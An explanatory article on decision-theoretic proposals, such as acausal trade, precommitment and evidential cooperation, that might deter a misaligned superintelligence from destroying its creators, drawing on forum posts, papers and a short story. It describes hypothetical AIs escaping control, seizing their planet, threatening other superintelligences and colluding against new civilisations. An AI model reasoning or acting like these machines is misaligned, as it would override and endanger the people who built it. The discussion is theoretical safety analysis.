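# Deterring misaligned superintelligences through the expectation of meeting aligned ones: acausal trade and precommitment across the cosmos

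## The proposal and the concepts it uses

A superintelligence is an artificial agent far more capable than humans in practically every domain. Writers on AI risk usually expect that a civilisation that built one with the wrong goals would go extinct, because the machine would use the planet's matter and energy for its own ends and nobody on the planet could stop it. A small literature in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty) and game theory (the study of how agents should choose when the outcome depends on one another's choices) discusses a possible exception. Other superintelligences may exist far away or come into existence later, and some of them may punish a machine that destroyed its makers. A machine that expects to meet them may decide that letting its makers live serves its own goals better.

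This literature consists mostly of forum posts, blog entries and working papers, few of them peer-reviewed, and one of its best-known texts is a short story.

### The situation

The standard example of a machine with an unintended goal is one that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine could escape the control of its creators, the biological civilisation that built it, and take over their planet. The creators could then no longer resist, but they would still occupy land and use energy that could go into paperclips. If the machine considered only its own planet, it would have no reason to keep them alive.

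An artificial superintelligence (ASI) can also think about the rest of the universe. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a recent forum post, starts from this point and uses the "grabby aliens" model developed by the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues. In this model, advanced civilisations expand fast, but they are so rare and so young that the light from their expansion has not yet reached Earth. If humanity has appeared early in cosmic history, other civilisations will probably follow, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. The ASI only needs to be unsure enough to take this possibility into account before it does something irreversible.

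### The three clauses

The most explicit version of the proposal comes from a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI. On 21 June 2022 MSRayne (2022), in *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens that don't exist yet*, called on humanity to send a message to civilisations beyond Earth as soon as possible. The message would contain what humans know about the alignment problem, which is the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, and as little other knowledge about AI as the explanation allows. It would also contain a promise. Humanity may one day solve the problem, spread through the cosmos with a superintelligence of its own and run into the territory of someone else's. In that event:

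1. If the other superintelligence is not aligned with the values of the civilisation that created it, humanity's side will "defect" against it.
2. If it is aligned, but its creators knew of humanity's promise and did not make the same promise and build it into their machine, humanity's side will still defect.
3. If it is aligned and its creators did make the promise, humanity's side will cooperate and share the universe with them. Humanity's superintelligence would confirm the promise by inspecting the other's source code.

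In game theory, to "defect" is to refuse to cooperate. MSRayne uses the word for two kinds of hostility, physical war and producing huge amounts of whatever the opponent disvalues. The second is possible only if the opponent's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, can go below zero. MSRayne jokingly asks whether anti-paperclips exist. For a machine that simply counts paperclips, the stock example, the worst possible score is zero, so the only threat against it is war and the loss of resources.

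Such a war would waste resources on an astronomical scale, and MSRayne accepts this because the prospect of waste gives the threat its force. The promise signals to any misaligned superintelligence elsewhere that it might do well to rewrite its own goals and become at least partly aligned. It has reason to do so if, judged by its present goals, it expects to lose less by rewriting them than by being punished. The promise therefore demands more than leaving the creators alive. The call for partial alignment also fits poorly with the promise's wording, which sorts machines into aligned and not aligned. A machine willing to give its creators a tenth of its resources would need to know whether a tenth is enough, and the post gives no threshold.

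All this protects aliens from their own machines. The benefit to humanity is less obvious, since a human civilisation that has built a misaligned superintelligence will be in no position to punish anybody. MSRayne argues that humanity is protected from its own machine in the same way. Suppose that machine is misaligned and believes it will later meet aligned superintelligences that hold large resources and have promised to be hostile to it. It would then rather set something aside for humans than risk annihilation, and the more of the future universe it expects such superintelligences to control, the more it will give up. In this case the promises of other civilisations protect humanity. Humanity's own promise helps only to the extent that it leads others to make theirs, or gives the machine reason to think they will.

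The harshest clause targets aligned superintelligences whose creators declined to join, and it follows from the same reasoning. Creators who receive the message gain its alignment knowledge and some protection from their own machine if it goes wrong. If they make no promise in return, they leave a larger share of the future to misaligned superintelligences, possibly including one built by humanity. MSRayne counts this as a defection in its own right, but allows that humanity might treat such people less harshly than a paperclip maximiser.

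The plan is weak on practicalities, as the post concedes. Radio signals from Earth stay legible for a few hundred light years at most, but the plan needs a range of millions or billions. The suggested alternatives include a giant mirror that makes the Sun appear to blink and bacteria with the message written into their DNA. MSRayne suspects that sending the message may require an aligned superintelligence in the first place. If humanity adopted the promise but never managed to send it, adopting it would still give humanity's own machine some evidence that other civilisations arrive at the same idea. The post also suggests in passing that the argument might work between AI research organisations on Earth, which can at least talk to one another.

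LessWrong's readers disliked the post. *Acausal Trade*, the forum's reference page on the wider subject, lists it with a score of −8, and commenters objected mainly to its reliance on threats. The post is still useful because it states the rule in full, whereas most other versions leave it vague.

### Earlier and later versions

The idea predates 2022. The philosopher Adam Elga published a related argument about deterring a human villain in 2004. Rolf Nelson proposed a way of deterring a rogue AI in 2007, and his *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) is a revised list of the ways it might fail. In 2011 or 2012, Scott Alexander wrote a story about two superintelligences that reach an agreement without meeting, which he republished as *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017). Morphism's *Even if we lose, we win* (January 2024) and Knight Lee's *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*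 (April 2025), both listed on *Acausal Trade*, followed MSRayne's 2022 post. *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil (February 2024), introduced general readers to cooperation without causal contact. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) examines a related idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2022 and 2024, that the preferences of advanced civilisations might amount to norms for everyone else. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* also concerns a broadcast, but of a warning rather than a threat.

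### Aligned with its own creators

In this argument, an aligned superintelligence pursues its creators' values, whether or not those are human values. A misaligned superintelligence has goals that differ from its creators' values.

Suppose a distant species wants above all to cover planets with blue moss, and it builds a superintelligence that does so. That machine is aligned, even though humans might find the result pointless. If another species detests the moss and its superintelligence spreads it anyway, that machine is misaligned, although the planets look the same. Anyone who applies the rule therefore has to know something about the creators as well as the machine.

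MSRayne gives two reasons for not demanding that every superintelligence serve human values. The first is that distant machines do not know what human values are, and humans could not explain them, because anyone able to write them out in full would already have solved much of the alignment problem. The second, weightier reason is that a civilisation that received a demand to build its machine for humanity's benefit would resent it, and would be less likely to make the promise on which humanity's own safety depends. A rule that refers to "the creators" also has the advantage that any civilisation can adopt it unchanged.

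MSRayne expects some overlap in values, arguing that species able to build superintelligences are likely to be highly social, and so to care about things like life, fairness and beauty more than they would by chance. This is a guess about how alien species evolve. The deterrence argument does not depend on it, but the degree of overlap affects how much humans should welcome a neighbouring superintelligence aligned with an alien species.

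### Precommitment

To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an action that one may later have no reason to take.

An everyday example is a writer who keeps missing deadlines and gives a friend a £500 cheque made out to a political party she detests. The friend agrees to post it if she hasn't finished her manuscript by 1 June. On 2 June, with the manuscript unfinished, posting the cheque does no good to anyone she cares about, and she would like it back. But if she had expected in May to get it back, the cheque would not have motivated her to work.

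Nuclear deterrence has the same structure with an opponent added. A government whose cities have been destroyed saves none of its citizens by retaliating. An attacker who foresees this may conclude that the government won't retaliate. The government can respond by giving up the later decision, for instance by leaving submarine crews standing orders to fire back without further instructions. If the attacker believes the orders will be carried out, it doesn't attack, and the crews never have to fire.

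In the argument about superintelligences, a punisher is an aligned superintelligence that has precommitted to act against those that betrayed their creators. Compliance means doing whatever the punisher's rule demands of a misaligned superintelligence, which includes at least sparing its creators. Like the ruined government, the punisher cannot bring back the dead by going to war, and the betrayal may have happened a billion years before it meets a paperclip maximiser.

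Civilisations face a further difficulty that the writer with the cheque does not, because the people who make the promise live before their superintelligence exists and those who would have to honour it live afterwards. Nelson lists this "credibility gap" among the ways his own deterrence scheme could fail, since people may lose the desire to follow through or may fulfil a vague promise in some trivial and convenient way. MSRayne tries to close the gap by having each civilisation write the promise into its superintelligence, where another could read it.

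### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The submarine crews and the friend with the cheque are deterrents because their targets know about them. The writer gave her friend the instructions herself, and governments announce their arsenals. A misaligned superintelligence that has just taken over its planet may not have heard from anyone. Whether it should still adjust its conduct to a punisher's policy depends on what it means to choose rationally, which decision theorists disagree about.

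The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Here the players are two copies of one computer program, running in separate rooms on identical inputs. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the copy's.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
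| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under *causal decision theory (CDT)*, an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. The agent's act has no effect in the other room, so the agent treats the copy's move as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating then yields 3p on average, and defecting yields 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p for any p, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, and each receives 1.

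Under *evidential decision theory (EDT)*, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Two copies of a program produce the same output from the same input, so if the agent learned that it would cooperate, it would also learn that its copy would, and it could expect a payoff of 3. If it learned that it would defect, it could expect 1. It therefore cooperates. Cooperation can be the better choice even if the players don't match perfectly. If the other player makes the same choice with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q, for defecting, so cooperating is better when q exceeds 5/7, about 71 per cent.

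*Functional decision theory (FDT)* and *updateless decision theory (UDT)* are closely related. An agent that follows either one chooses the policy or decision procedure whose output is best wherever it is run or predicted. Here, the same procedure runs in both rooms. If its output is "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 3; if its output is "defect", the agent gets 1, so it cooperates. According to *Acausal Trade*, a CDT agent treats its own algorithm as something the rest of the universe did not cause, whereas a UDT agent treats its algorithm as having both causes and effects.

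FDT and EDT agree about the copy but disagree in other cases. In the standard thought experiment, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Taking up smoking would be evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, although some of its defenders deny this. An FDT agent smokes if it enjoys smoking, because the gene does not run or predict the agent's decision procedure and no output of that procedure can change the gene.

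The theories diverge again when the players move in turn, and this version of the dilemma bears directly on promises and threats. The first player can reliably predict the second, and cooperates only if it foresees that the second will answer cooperation with cooperation. The second player sees the first move before choosing. If the first player has cooperated, a CDT agent defects, since 5 is more than 3. An EDT agent does the same, because it already knows the other's move and its own choice gives no further evidence about it. The first player foresees this and so never cooperates with either agent, which leaves them with 1. A UDT agent chooses a complete policy before it sees the first move. Answering cooperation with cooperation brings 3 and always defecting brings 1, so it adopts the first policy and keeps to it. An FDT agent reaches the same result because it reasons that the first player's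 prediction depends on the very procedure it is now running. Because of how they choose, UDT and FDT agents act as though they had bound themselves beforehand, without needing a friend with a cheque.

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* applies the theories to a machine that has taken over its planet. A CDT machine spares its creators only if it expects this to cause something that serves its goals, such as avoiding retaliation by someone it will later meet. An EDT machine might spare them because doing so would be evidence that it will fare well in such a meeting, but it might kill them if it believed that the machines that survive are ruthless. In the post's ranking, the motive is strongest for an FDT or UDT machine, which may reason that its treatment of its creators is correlated with how similar machines elsewhere treat theirs. The ranking is a judgement, not a calculated result,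 and the FDT or UDT motive requires that enough machines reason alike and that the machine cares what the others do.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "superrationality" for the reasoning that leads such players to cooperate. A superrational player assumes that the others, being equally rational and in the same position, will reason as it does, so it makes the choice that is best if everyone makes it.

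*Acausal Trade* recounts Hofstadter's own example of twenty players who do not know one another. If exactly one player asks for a billion-dollar prize, that player gets it. Otherwise nobody gets anything. For a CDT player, asking is never worse than keeping quiet, so twenty CDT players all ask and get nothing. They would also get nothing if they all kept quiet. The superrational solution is for each player to ask with a probability of one in twenty, for example by rolling a twenty-sided die. Exactly one player then asks about 38 per cent of the time, which gives each player expected winnings of roughly 19 million dollars. No other probability gives higher expected winnings if all the players use it.

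The philosopher Gary Drescher developed the idea of superrationality into an ethical theory for agents that are identical, or similar enough for each to infer the other's conduct from its own. MSRayne's proposal fits awkwardly with this tradition. MSRayne accepts that cooperation is the superrational choice for two superintelligences, but still recommends promising war against misaligned ones, because the promise is supposed to change their behaviour long before any meeting. The parties are also in different positions, since the misaligned superintelligence can spare or destroy its creators, while the punisher can only retaliate later. The question "What if everyone chose as I do?" has a clear meaning for twenty players with the same die, but for a paperclip maximiser and the guardian of an alien civilisation, someone first has to work out what choosing alike would be.

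## What makes the coordination acausal

A paperclip maximiser that has taken over its planet may decide within days what to do with its creators, while the superintelligence that might punish it may not exist for another hundred million years. Writers call the link between them "acausal", a word that covers several kinds of connection, some of which involve a good deal of ordinary causation.

### Four connections between the two sides

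In the simplest case, humanity transmits its promise at the speed of light, an alien civilisation receives it, and the builders there act on it. This connection is causal. In *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, MSRayne calls the plan a kind of acausal coordination but adds that it is "not entirely acausal", because someone has to send the message. The acausal part is humanity's own protection, since its machine would be responding to alien promises before any alien signal had reached Earth.

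A machine can also predict a meeting that nobody has announced, and its forecast then takes the place of the announcement. The meeting will still be a physical event, with inspections, negotiations and perhaps a war, and what the machine did to its creators will help cause what happens there.

Some agents will never meet, and they may live so far apart that light from one can never reach the other. Neither can then observe, reward or punish the other. If they reason alike, each one's choice is still evidence about the other's, as with two copies of one program in separate rooms. Each agent affects only its own region, but what it does there matters to the other if the other's goals extend that far.

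A distant civilisation might simulate the machine to find out how it treats its creators, and the machine might be unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Sparing its creators causes the simulator to see a merciful machine and respond to it only if the machine is the simulation. This is presumably why a commenter on the short forum post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* thinks that trade based on simulations can work even for agents that follow causal decision theory. A machine that simulates a possible punisher, by contrast, is only making a forecast.

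### Acausal trade in the strict sense

*Acausal Trade*, which Joshua Fox and others began as a wiki article in 2012, describes an exchange in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. The agents may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence of each other's existence.

In the article's example, program T mainly needs time and program S mainly needs space. Suppose that each is equally likely to be in an environment rich in time or one rich in space, and that a program gets 10 units of value from an environment that suits it and 1 from the other kind. If each works only for itself, its expected value is 5.5. If each runs the other program whenever its environment suits the other better, T has a 50% chance of getting 10 from its own environment and a 50% chance of getting 10 from S's, so its expected value is 10. S's expected value is also 10.

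*Acausal Trade* argues that cheating would fail against a sufficiently intelligent partner. A program that accepted help and gave none would expect 10.5, but the partner would predict the cheating, including a last-minute change of mind, and withhold its help, leaving the program back at 5.5.

Besides good prediction, the exchange requires each agent to assign some probability to the existence of a partner that would trade. The weaker agent must be able to do something the stronger one values enough to trade for. Both must also care about what happens in places they will never reach. A machine that valued only the paperclips in its own galaxy would gain nothing from paperclips made elsewhere.

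*Acausal Trade* adds that in the "truly acausal" case the agents can't count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. By that standard, a paperclip maximiser that spares its creators because it fears a war is not trading acausally, since retaliation is causal. The acausal part of the deterrence argument is on the punisher's side.

### What each side can cause

Suppose a machine seizes its planet in year 0. A civilisation 150 million light years away builds an aligned superintelligence in year 100 million and commits it to punishing betrayal. If both expand at nine-tenths of the speed of light, they meet in about year 133 million.

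Whether the machine's creators still exist at that point depends on what the machine did in year 0, and the punisher's response depends on whether they exist. Sparing them therefore causes better treatment in the sense that CDT recognises. A CDT machine has a reason to spare them if it expects the meeting and expects the punisher to act as committed. It has no such reason if it expects the other side to attack and seize its resources regardless.

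The punisher's commitment can't have caused the machine to spare its creators, because it came a hundred million years after that choice. Even if the distant civilisation had made the commitment in year 0, news of it would have taken 150 million years to arrive. The machine's forecast connects the commitment to its choice. If such forecasts are accurate, machines tend to spare their creators only in a universe where later superintelligences punish betrayal. An FDT agent in the punisher's position counts this as a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes, because the forecast was about the procedure it is now running. A CDT agent doesn't, because nothing it does now can affect what the machine chose in year 0.

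CDT agents could still have causal reasons to punish. A public commitment may reach machines not yet built, and a war may deter onlookers. Caspar Oesterheld (2017) notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that CDT agents would modify themselves to behave like non-causal ones in some problems where others act on predictions of their choices. But a CDT agent has reason to do this only where the modification can influence the prediction. It would therefore have reason to punish betrayals that its public commitment could have prevented and to overlook earlier ones. A machine in year 0 that expected only such punishers could infer that they would not punish it.

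Before a punisher that uses EDT learns what other machines have done, it can treat its own commitment to punish as evidence that they behaved better. Once it meets a machine whose creators are dead, punishing that machine is no longer evidence of anything better. *Implications of ECL*, an informally circulated document, makes the general point that people who use EDT can only influence what they haven't yet learned about, so learning more can reduce their power. An EDT superintelligence would therefore have to commit to punishing before it learns what the other machines did.

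The machine in year 0 also forecasts what a whole population of later superintelligences will do, since it knows nothing about this particular punisher. One punisher's commitment matters to that forecast only to the extent that it correlates with the commitments of others like it, so the argument requires correlation among the punishers as well as prediction by their targets.

### "The Demiurge's Older Brother"

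Scott Alexander's *The Demiurge's Older Brother* combines the fear of meeting an older superintelligence with the backward-looking commitment in one conversation. In the story, set 2.3 billion years ago, the inhabitants of a dying planet have built an AI called 9-tsiak to maximise a variable called A. Within milliseconds 9-tsiak concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that one even a few days older would be stronger and would probably destroy it.

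9-tsiak can't win such a war, but in a few thousand years it could build weapons that ruin large regions of space for everybody, and use them to bargain for terms of surrender. It sees no reason to wait for the actual enemy, so it simulates the oldest superintelligence that could exist in a sealed part of its mind and opens the negotiation with a threat.

The simulated Older Brother answers that it is afraid. The exercise stipulates that it is the oldest, but when it woke up it couldn't know this, and the odds were against it. It too spent its first milliseconds negotiating a surrender. It asks 9-tsiak to imagine a universe with two stars, a thousand light years apart, each with a civilisation at about the same stage. A superintelligence wakes up at one of them. Either it is the first, or the other star produced a superintelligence within the last thousand years that hasn't reached it yet,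 in which case the newer one is doomed.

Both possible superintelligences can work this out and promise that whichever turns out stronger will protect the other's values as far as this isn't too inconvenient. They might merge their goals in a "values handshake", or the stronger might leave the weaker alone with its own star. Older Brother says each thereby replaces an even chance of being destroyed with near-certain survival, and 9-tsiak accepts.

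The commenter aphyer pointed out that the bargain assumes diminishing returns. If the winner of a war would hold both stars, an AI whose utility is proportional to its number of stars values a 50 per cent chance of both as much as one for certain. If its utility is the square root of that number, the gamble is worth about 0.71 and the certain star is worth 1. aphyer's paperclip maximiser, which has linear utility, would take a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe over a guaranteed half. The bargain could still be worthwhile for it if war would destroy or use up many resources, or if the two sides' goals were highly compatible.

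Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare the biological civilisation that would one day create it, since it can't promote its values if it never exists. 9-tsiak replies that nonexistent beings have no leverage. Older Brother commits that, if it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that has not committed to sparing that civilisation in the case where Older Brother doesn't exist yet. 9-tsiak objects that Older Brother will already exist by then and will gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Older Brother refers it to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay once safely in town. 9-tsiak gives in and agrees to leave every inhabited or potentially inhabited system untouched, to send no signals or probes there, and to hide its large engineering works.

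The last scene takes place on Earth in 2114. A man asks the Demiurge, an AI that has existed for sixty years, why no aliens colonised Earth, and the Demiurge says it was responsible. The reader can infer that 9-tsiak, which feared an older brother, was itself an older brother to the Demiurge, and that it stayed away from Earth because of what it expected from AIs like the Demiurge.

The story's threat protects the creators of the other superintelligence. 9-tsiak's own makers benefit only if they are among the species whose systems it must leave alone. MSRayne's rule instead concerns what a machine does to its own creators. The same reasoning applies, but the Demiurge has a selfish reason for its threat, its own existence, which a punisher defending an alien species lacks.

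A commenter called Loquat thought that an AI considering the policy wouldn't even have a selfish interest in it, because the AI already exists and nothing it does can change that. Loquat argued that it would do better to make peace with existing AIs and conquer every civilisation that hasn't built one, to keep out new competitors, and called this the "market collusion" theory of AI. The objection is sound if the AI follows CDT, but it doesn't remove 9-tsiak's fear, because 9-tsiak only has to believe that the AIs it will meet reason differently.

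### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

9-tsiak expects to meet its counterpart one day, but evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires no meeting. Oesterheld introduces it with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty participants receive the same letter and answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives each of the others $2, and answering D gives the participant $5. Each participant gets $5 if everyone answers D and 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone answers C. A participant who answers D while everyone else answers C gets $43. D is always better for anyone who considers only causal effects, because it adds $5 whatever the others answer.

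Participants also learn from the letter that they think alike about such puzzles. Suppose that answering C should raise a participant's estimate of each other participant's chance of answering C by d. The expected gain from the others is then $38 × d, which exceeds $5 if d is above about 13 percentage points. With a million other participants, d only has to exceed 0.00025 percentage points. A weak correlation is enough if there are many agents, which is why the theory needs a large universe.

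Oesterheld argues that the universe, or a multiverse, is probably that large, and that some distant agents think about these questions much as humans do but have different goals. In his example, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering has almost run out of suffering to reduce. It can either add 1 unit to its own goal or create a happy society with art and science, which adds 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere. Far away, an agent that cares about art has made its world interesting but left plenty of easily preventable suffering. If the suffering reducer builds the happy society, this is evidence that the art lover will relieve the suffering.

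This cooperation doesn't require each pair of agents to help each other. Oesterheld argues that an agent should also help those who can do nothing for it, because its choice may correlate with the choices of agents who can help it but whom it can't help.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) formalizes the idea. Its agents live in separate universes and belong to types, each with its own values and circumstances. Treutlein assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of contributions from all the universes, and that only an agent's type matters, not which universe it lives in. With many universes, what an agent produces for itself in its own universe becomes negligible, so its expected gain or loss depends on the other agents.

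For an agent of type t, a compromise brings gains from trade if

Σ p(t′ | t) × G(t′) ≥ p(t | t) × L.

Here p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any other agent having type t′. G(t′) is what t's values gain when an agent of type t′ compromises, and L is what they lose when an agent of type t compromises. The sum is over all types other than t. With just two types, G = 3 and L = 1, compromising is worthwhile if the probability of the other type is at least a quarter. An agent that is certain everyone shares its type has nobody to trade with.

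The gains from a deal can shrink faster than the probability that another agent has a different goal. Suppose each agent has one of two goals, and q is the probability that another agent's goal differs from its own. Each agent divides one unit of resources between the goals, and the value to a goal is the square root of the resources spent on it. If every agent gives a share x to the other goal, each expects a value of (1 − q)√(1 − x) + q√x from every other agent, compared with 1 − q without a deal. This expected value is highest when x = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

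| Probability q of the other goal | Share given to the other goal | Gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease" because when there are fewer partners to expect, each partner also contributes less. Treutlein finds that the decrease is roughly quadratic with square-root returns and slower with logarithmic returns, where the first resources spent on a goal are worth a great deal.

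ECL could lead a misaligned machine to spare its creators only if the right trading partners exist. According to *Implications of ECL*, some distant agents would have to value the survival of civilisations like humanity above anything else the machine could do for them with the same resources. Those agents' choices would also have to correlate with the machine's. The document's rough guess is that, among humans with opposed moral priorities, one person's decision is at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people on the other side as about people on their own. A paperclip maximiser's decision is presumably weaker evidence than that about an alien moralist's.

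ECL is also poorly suited to punishment. Treutlein considers coercion irrelevant to it at first sight, since no one makes explicit threats, though threats might still set the starting point for the bargaining that the parties imagine. The deterrence argument mainly borrows the idea from ECL that punishers, who may never meet, can treat their own commitment as evidence about the others' commitments.

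### Which side's decision theory matters

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (online by February 2026) puts machines that follow causal decision theory (CDT) last in its ranking of motives. This is misleading when a machine expects to meet an aligned superintelligence, because a CDT machine can respond fully to the prospect of punishment. It can use its living creators as proof of good conduct.

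Most of the post's own reasons are also causal, since they don't require the machine to believe that its choice is correlated with anyone else's. Killing the creators is irreversible, so waiting preserves options. An alien superintelligence might also observe or infer what happened to the creators and retaliate or exclude the machine from coalitions. Keeping them alive reduces this risk and takes comparatively few resources.

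Only FDT and UDT provide a separate motive, which comes from the machine's correlation with similar machines elsewhere. This motive is less direct than the fear of losing a war, because a paperclip maximiser has no direct interest in whether those machines spare their creators. It gains only if the same disposition makes them easier to coexist or trade with. EDT could even weaken the deterrent, since an EDT machine may treat its own ruthlessness as evidence that it will survive, which CDT ignores.

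The punisher's decision theory matters more than the machine's. Whichever theory the machine follows, it has no reason to fear this punishment unless enough later superintelligences would punish a betrayal they could not have influenced.

### Whether a message adds anything

On 12 November 2025 the LessWrong users James_Miller and avturchin posted *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*. They want to use existing radio transmitters to tell other civilisations that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence, and that nobody should run code or build anything on instructions from Earth without first checking who controls the planet. The message could also include a rule that recipients should treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well, and that humanity would do the same for AIs built by the recipients.

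The authors suggest aiming the broadcast at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. If a machine takes over Earth ten years after the broadcast, the message will have travelled only ten light years, and nobody in Andromeda will have heard it, let alone answered. But the machine will know that the message is on its way and can't be recalled. A commenter on *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* therefore insists that the transmission be public, because its aim is to restrain the future AI.

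The warning could also make a later meeting more dangerous for the machine. If recipients refuse to run its code, it has to send ships. Ships travelling at nine-tenths of the speed of light would reach Andromeda about 280,000 years after the warning, which would give the defenders time to arm themselves. The machine would also have to wait some five million years for a round trip before it could infer anything from Andromeda's silence. The authors expect the delay and the poorer prospects to make a takeover slightly less attractive. One commenter expected the reverse, that an expansionist machine would hurry.

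Critics doubted that anyone suitable was listening. One argued that a civilisation spends only a couple of centuries between learning to receive radio and developing superintelligence, so the chance of reaching one in time is nearly zero. Others asked for calculations of the required power and receiver size. The reply was that advanced civilisations may have enormous receivers, but this raises the question of why they would need a warning. A defender answered that the senders could still ask them for help, and that the rule about treating creators well applies whatever the recipients' age.

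That answer saves the rule, but it means the message would add little. A civilisation old enough to punish Earth's machine has had enough time to think of the rule itself, and a machine on Earth can predict this without any broadcast. The message might persuade some civilisations that would otherwise not have bothered with the rule. Its other effect, the minimum claimed for it, is that it would enter the machine's training data and draw attention to aliens, which a published essay could also do.

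### Whether distant minds can be modelled

All of these connections except the broadcast depend on someone being able to predict minds they have never observed. In the discussion under *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, one participant doubted that such predictions could support a system of trade. Every known formal decision theory has serious flaws, so nobody can confidently derive acausal trade from one. There are also too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each could only sample a few and base its policy on the statistics. The others would then be tempted to take the benefits without giving anything in return.

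The reply was that the number of simulators grows with the number of civilisations. If each civilisation simulates a million others chosen at random, each is also simulated a million times on average, however many there are. Civilisations could then reward only those they see rewarding others. This solves the free-riding problem in principle, but it assumes that every participant can run a million accurate simulations and knows which kinds of civilisation to sample from. The person who replied left open whether anyone could reach such an arrangement.

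Mutual simulation also creates an infinite regress, because A's simulation of B must include B's simulation of A, which must include another simulation of B, and so on. *Acausal normalcy* proposes that agents instead write out arguments or formal proofs about each other. It cites constructions that avoid the regress and are related to Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. A commenter on the post compared this with ECL, which needs no simulation because an agent cooperates only with those whose decisions it can show to be tied to its own.

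*Acausal Trade* proposes an even weaker requirement. It may be enough to know, with some probability, that the other agent is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function and a use for resources. An agent unsure which partners exist can spread its favours over many possible ones in proportion to their probability, but this uncertainty reduces the gains from trade. In Treutlein's model, doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to cooperate lower the probability of finding a partner, and the double decrease then applies.

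Deterrence requires less detail than trade does. A machine about to kill its creators needs only a rough estimate of how many later superintelligences will punish the act and how severely, not a detailed model of any particular alien. Such an estimate may be feasible, but if the machine derives it from general considerations and would reach the same answer whatever later superintelligences actually did, a punisher's policy has no effect on the machine's decision. Committing to punish is therefore worthwhile only if the machine can forecast well enough for its estimate to change with the policy. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* includes a similar argument from one contributor, that updateless reasoning can exploit coordination that already exists but doesn't help to establish it among agents that had never thought of one another.

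## What the misaligned superintelligence has to weigh

A paperclip maximiser that lets its creators live immediately gives up land and energy it could have used for paperclips. If it kills them, it may lose much more to a punisher hundreds of millions of years later, or it may never meet one. To compare these losses, it needs to estimate how likely it is to meet a punisher and who would win a war between them.

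### The grabby aliens model

The first estimate usually starts from the grabby aliens model. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides aliens into quiet and loud ones. Loud civilisations expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control. "Grabby" civilisations are a simplified version of these. They all spread from their origins in every direction at the same constant speed, and stop where they meet a neighbour. None can arise in a region that another already controls.

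The first of the model's three parameters is a power, n, that describes how the chance of a civilisation appearing grows with time. Evolution may have to pass several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If there are six, doubling the available time makes success 64 times as likely. The paper estimates from the timing of events in Earth's history that n is plausibly between 3 and 12, and uses 6 as a cautious middle value.

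The second parameter sets how often grabby civilisations arise, which Hanson and colleagues infer from the current age of the universe. The third is the speed of expansion, which they conclude is more than half the speed of light. If civilisations expanded slowly, astronomers should see huge altered regions in the sky, and they see none. Civilisations expanding at close to the speed of light would arrive soon after becoming visible, so few observers would ever see one coming.

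The model was built to explain why humanity has appeared so early. Small stars can last for trillions of years. If their planets are habitable and evolution has several hard steps, almost all advanced life should arise in the distant future. Grabby civilisations would set a deadline, because once they fill the universe, no empty regions remain where later civilisations could arise.

On these assumptions, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A civilisation expanding from Earth would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, which Durham University's *Scientists' model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) rounds to a billion. The paper gives detailed results for two combinations of parameters:

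| Expansion speed | Power n | Shortest 1% of waits | Middle half of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light | 6 | Up to 19 million years | 490 million to 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters of the speed of light | 12 | Up to 6 million years | 190 million to 880 million years |

Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens after two civilisations meet. They might fight or keep a peaceful border. The model also doesn't distinguish civilisations by their values, so a misaligned superintelligence that killed its creators and then expanded would count as grabby. The chance of meeting another grabby civilisation is therefore only an upper limit on the chance of meeting a punisher. If a machine will have ten neighbours and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a punisher, it has a 9.6 per cent chance of meeting at least one.

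The speed estimate depends on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without leaving much for telescopes to detect. An empty sky would then be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding nearby, and a misaligned superintelligence could have a much closer neighbour than the table suggests.

### What humanity's existence is evidence of

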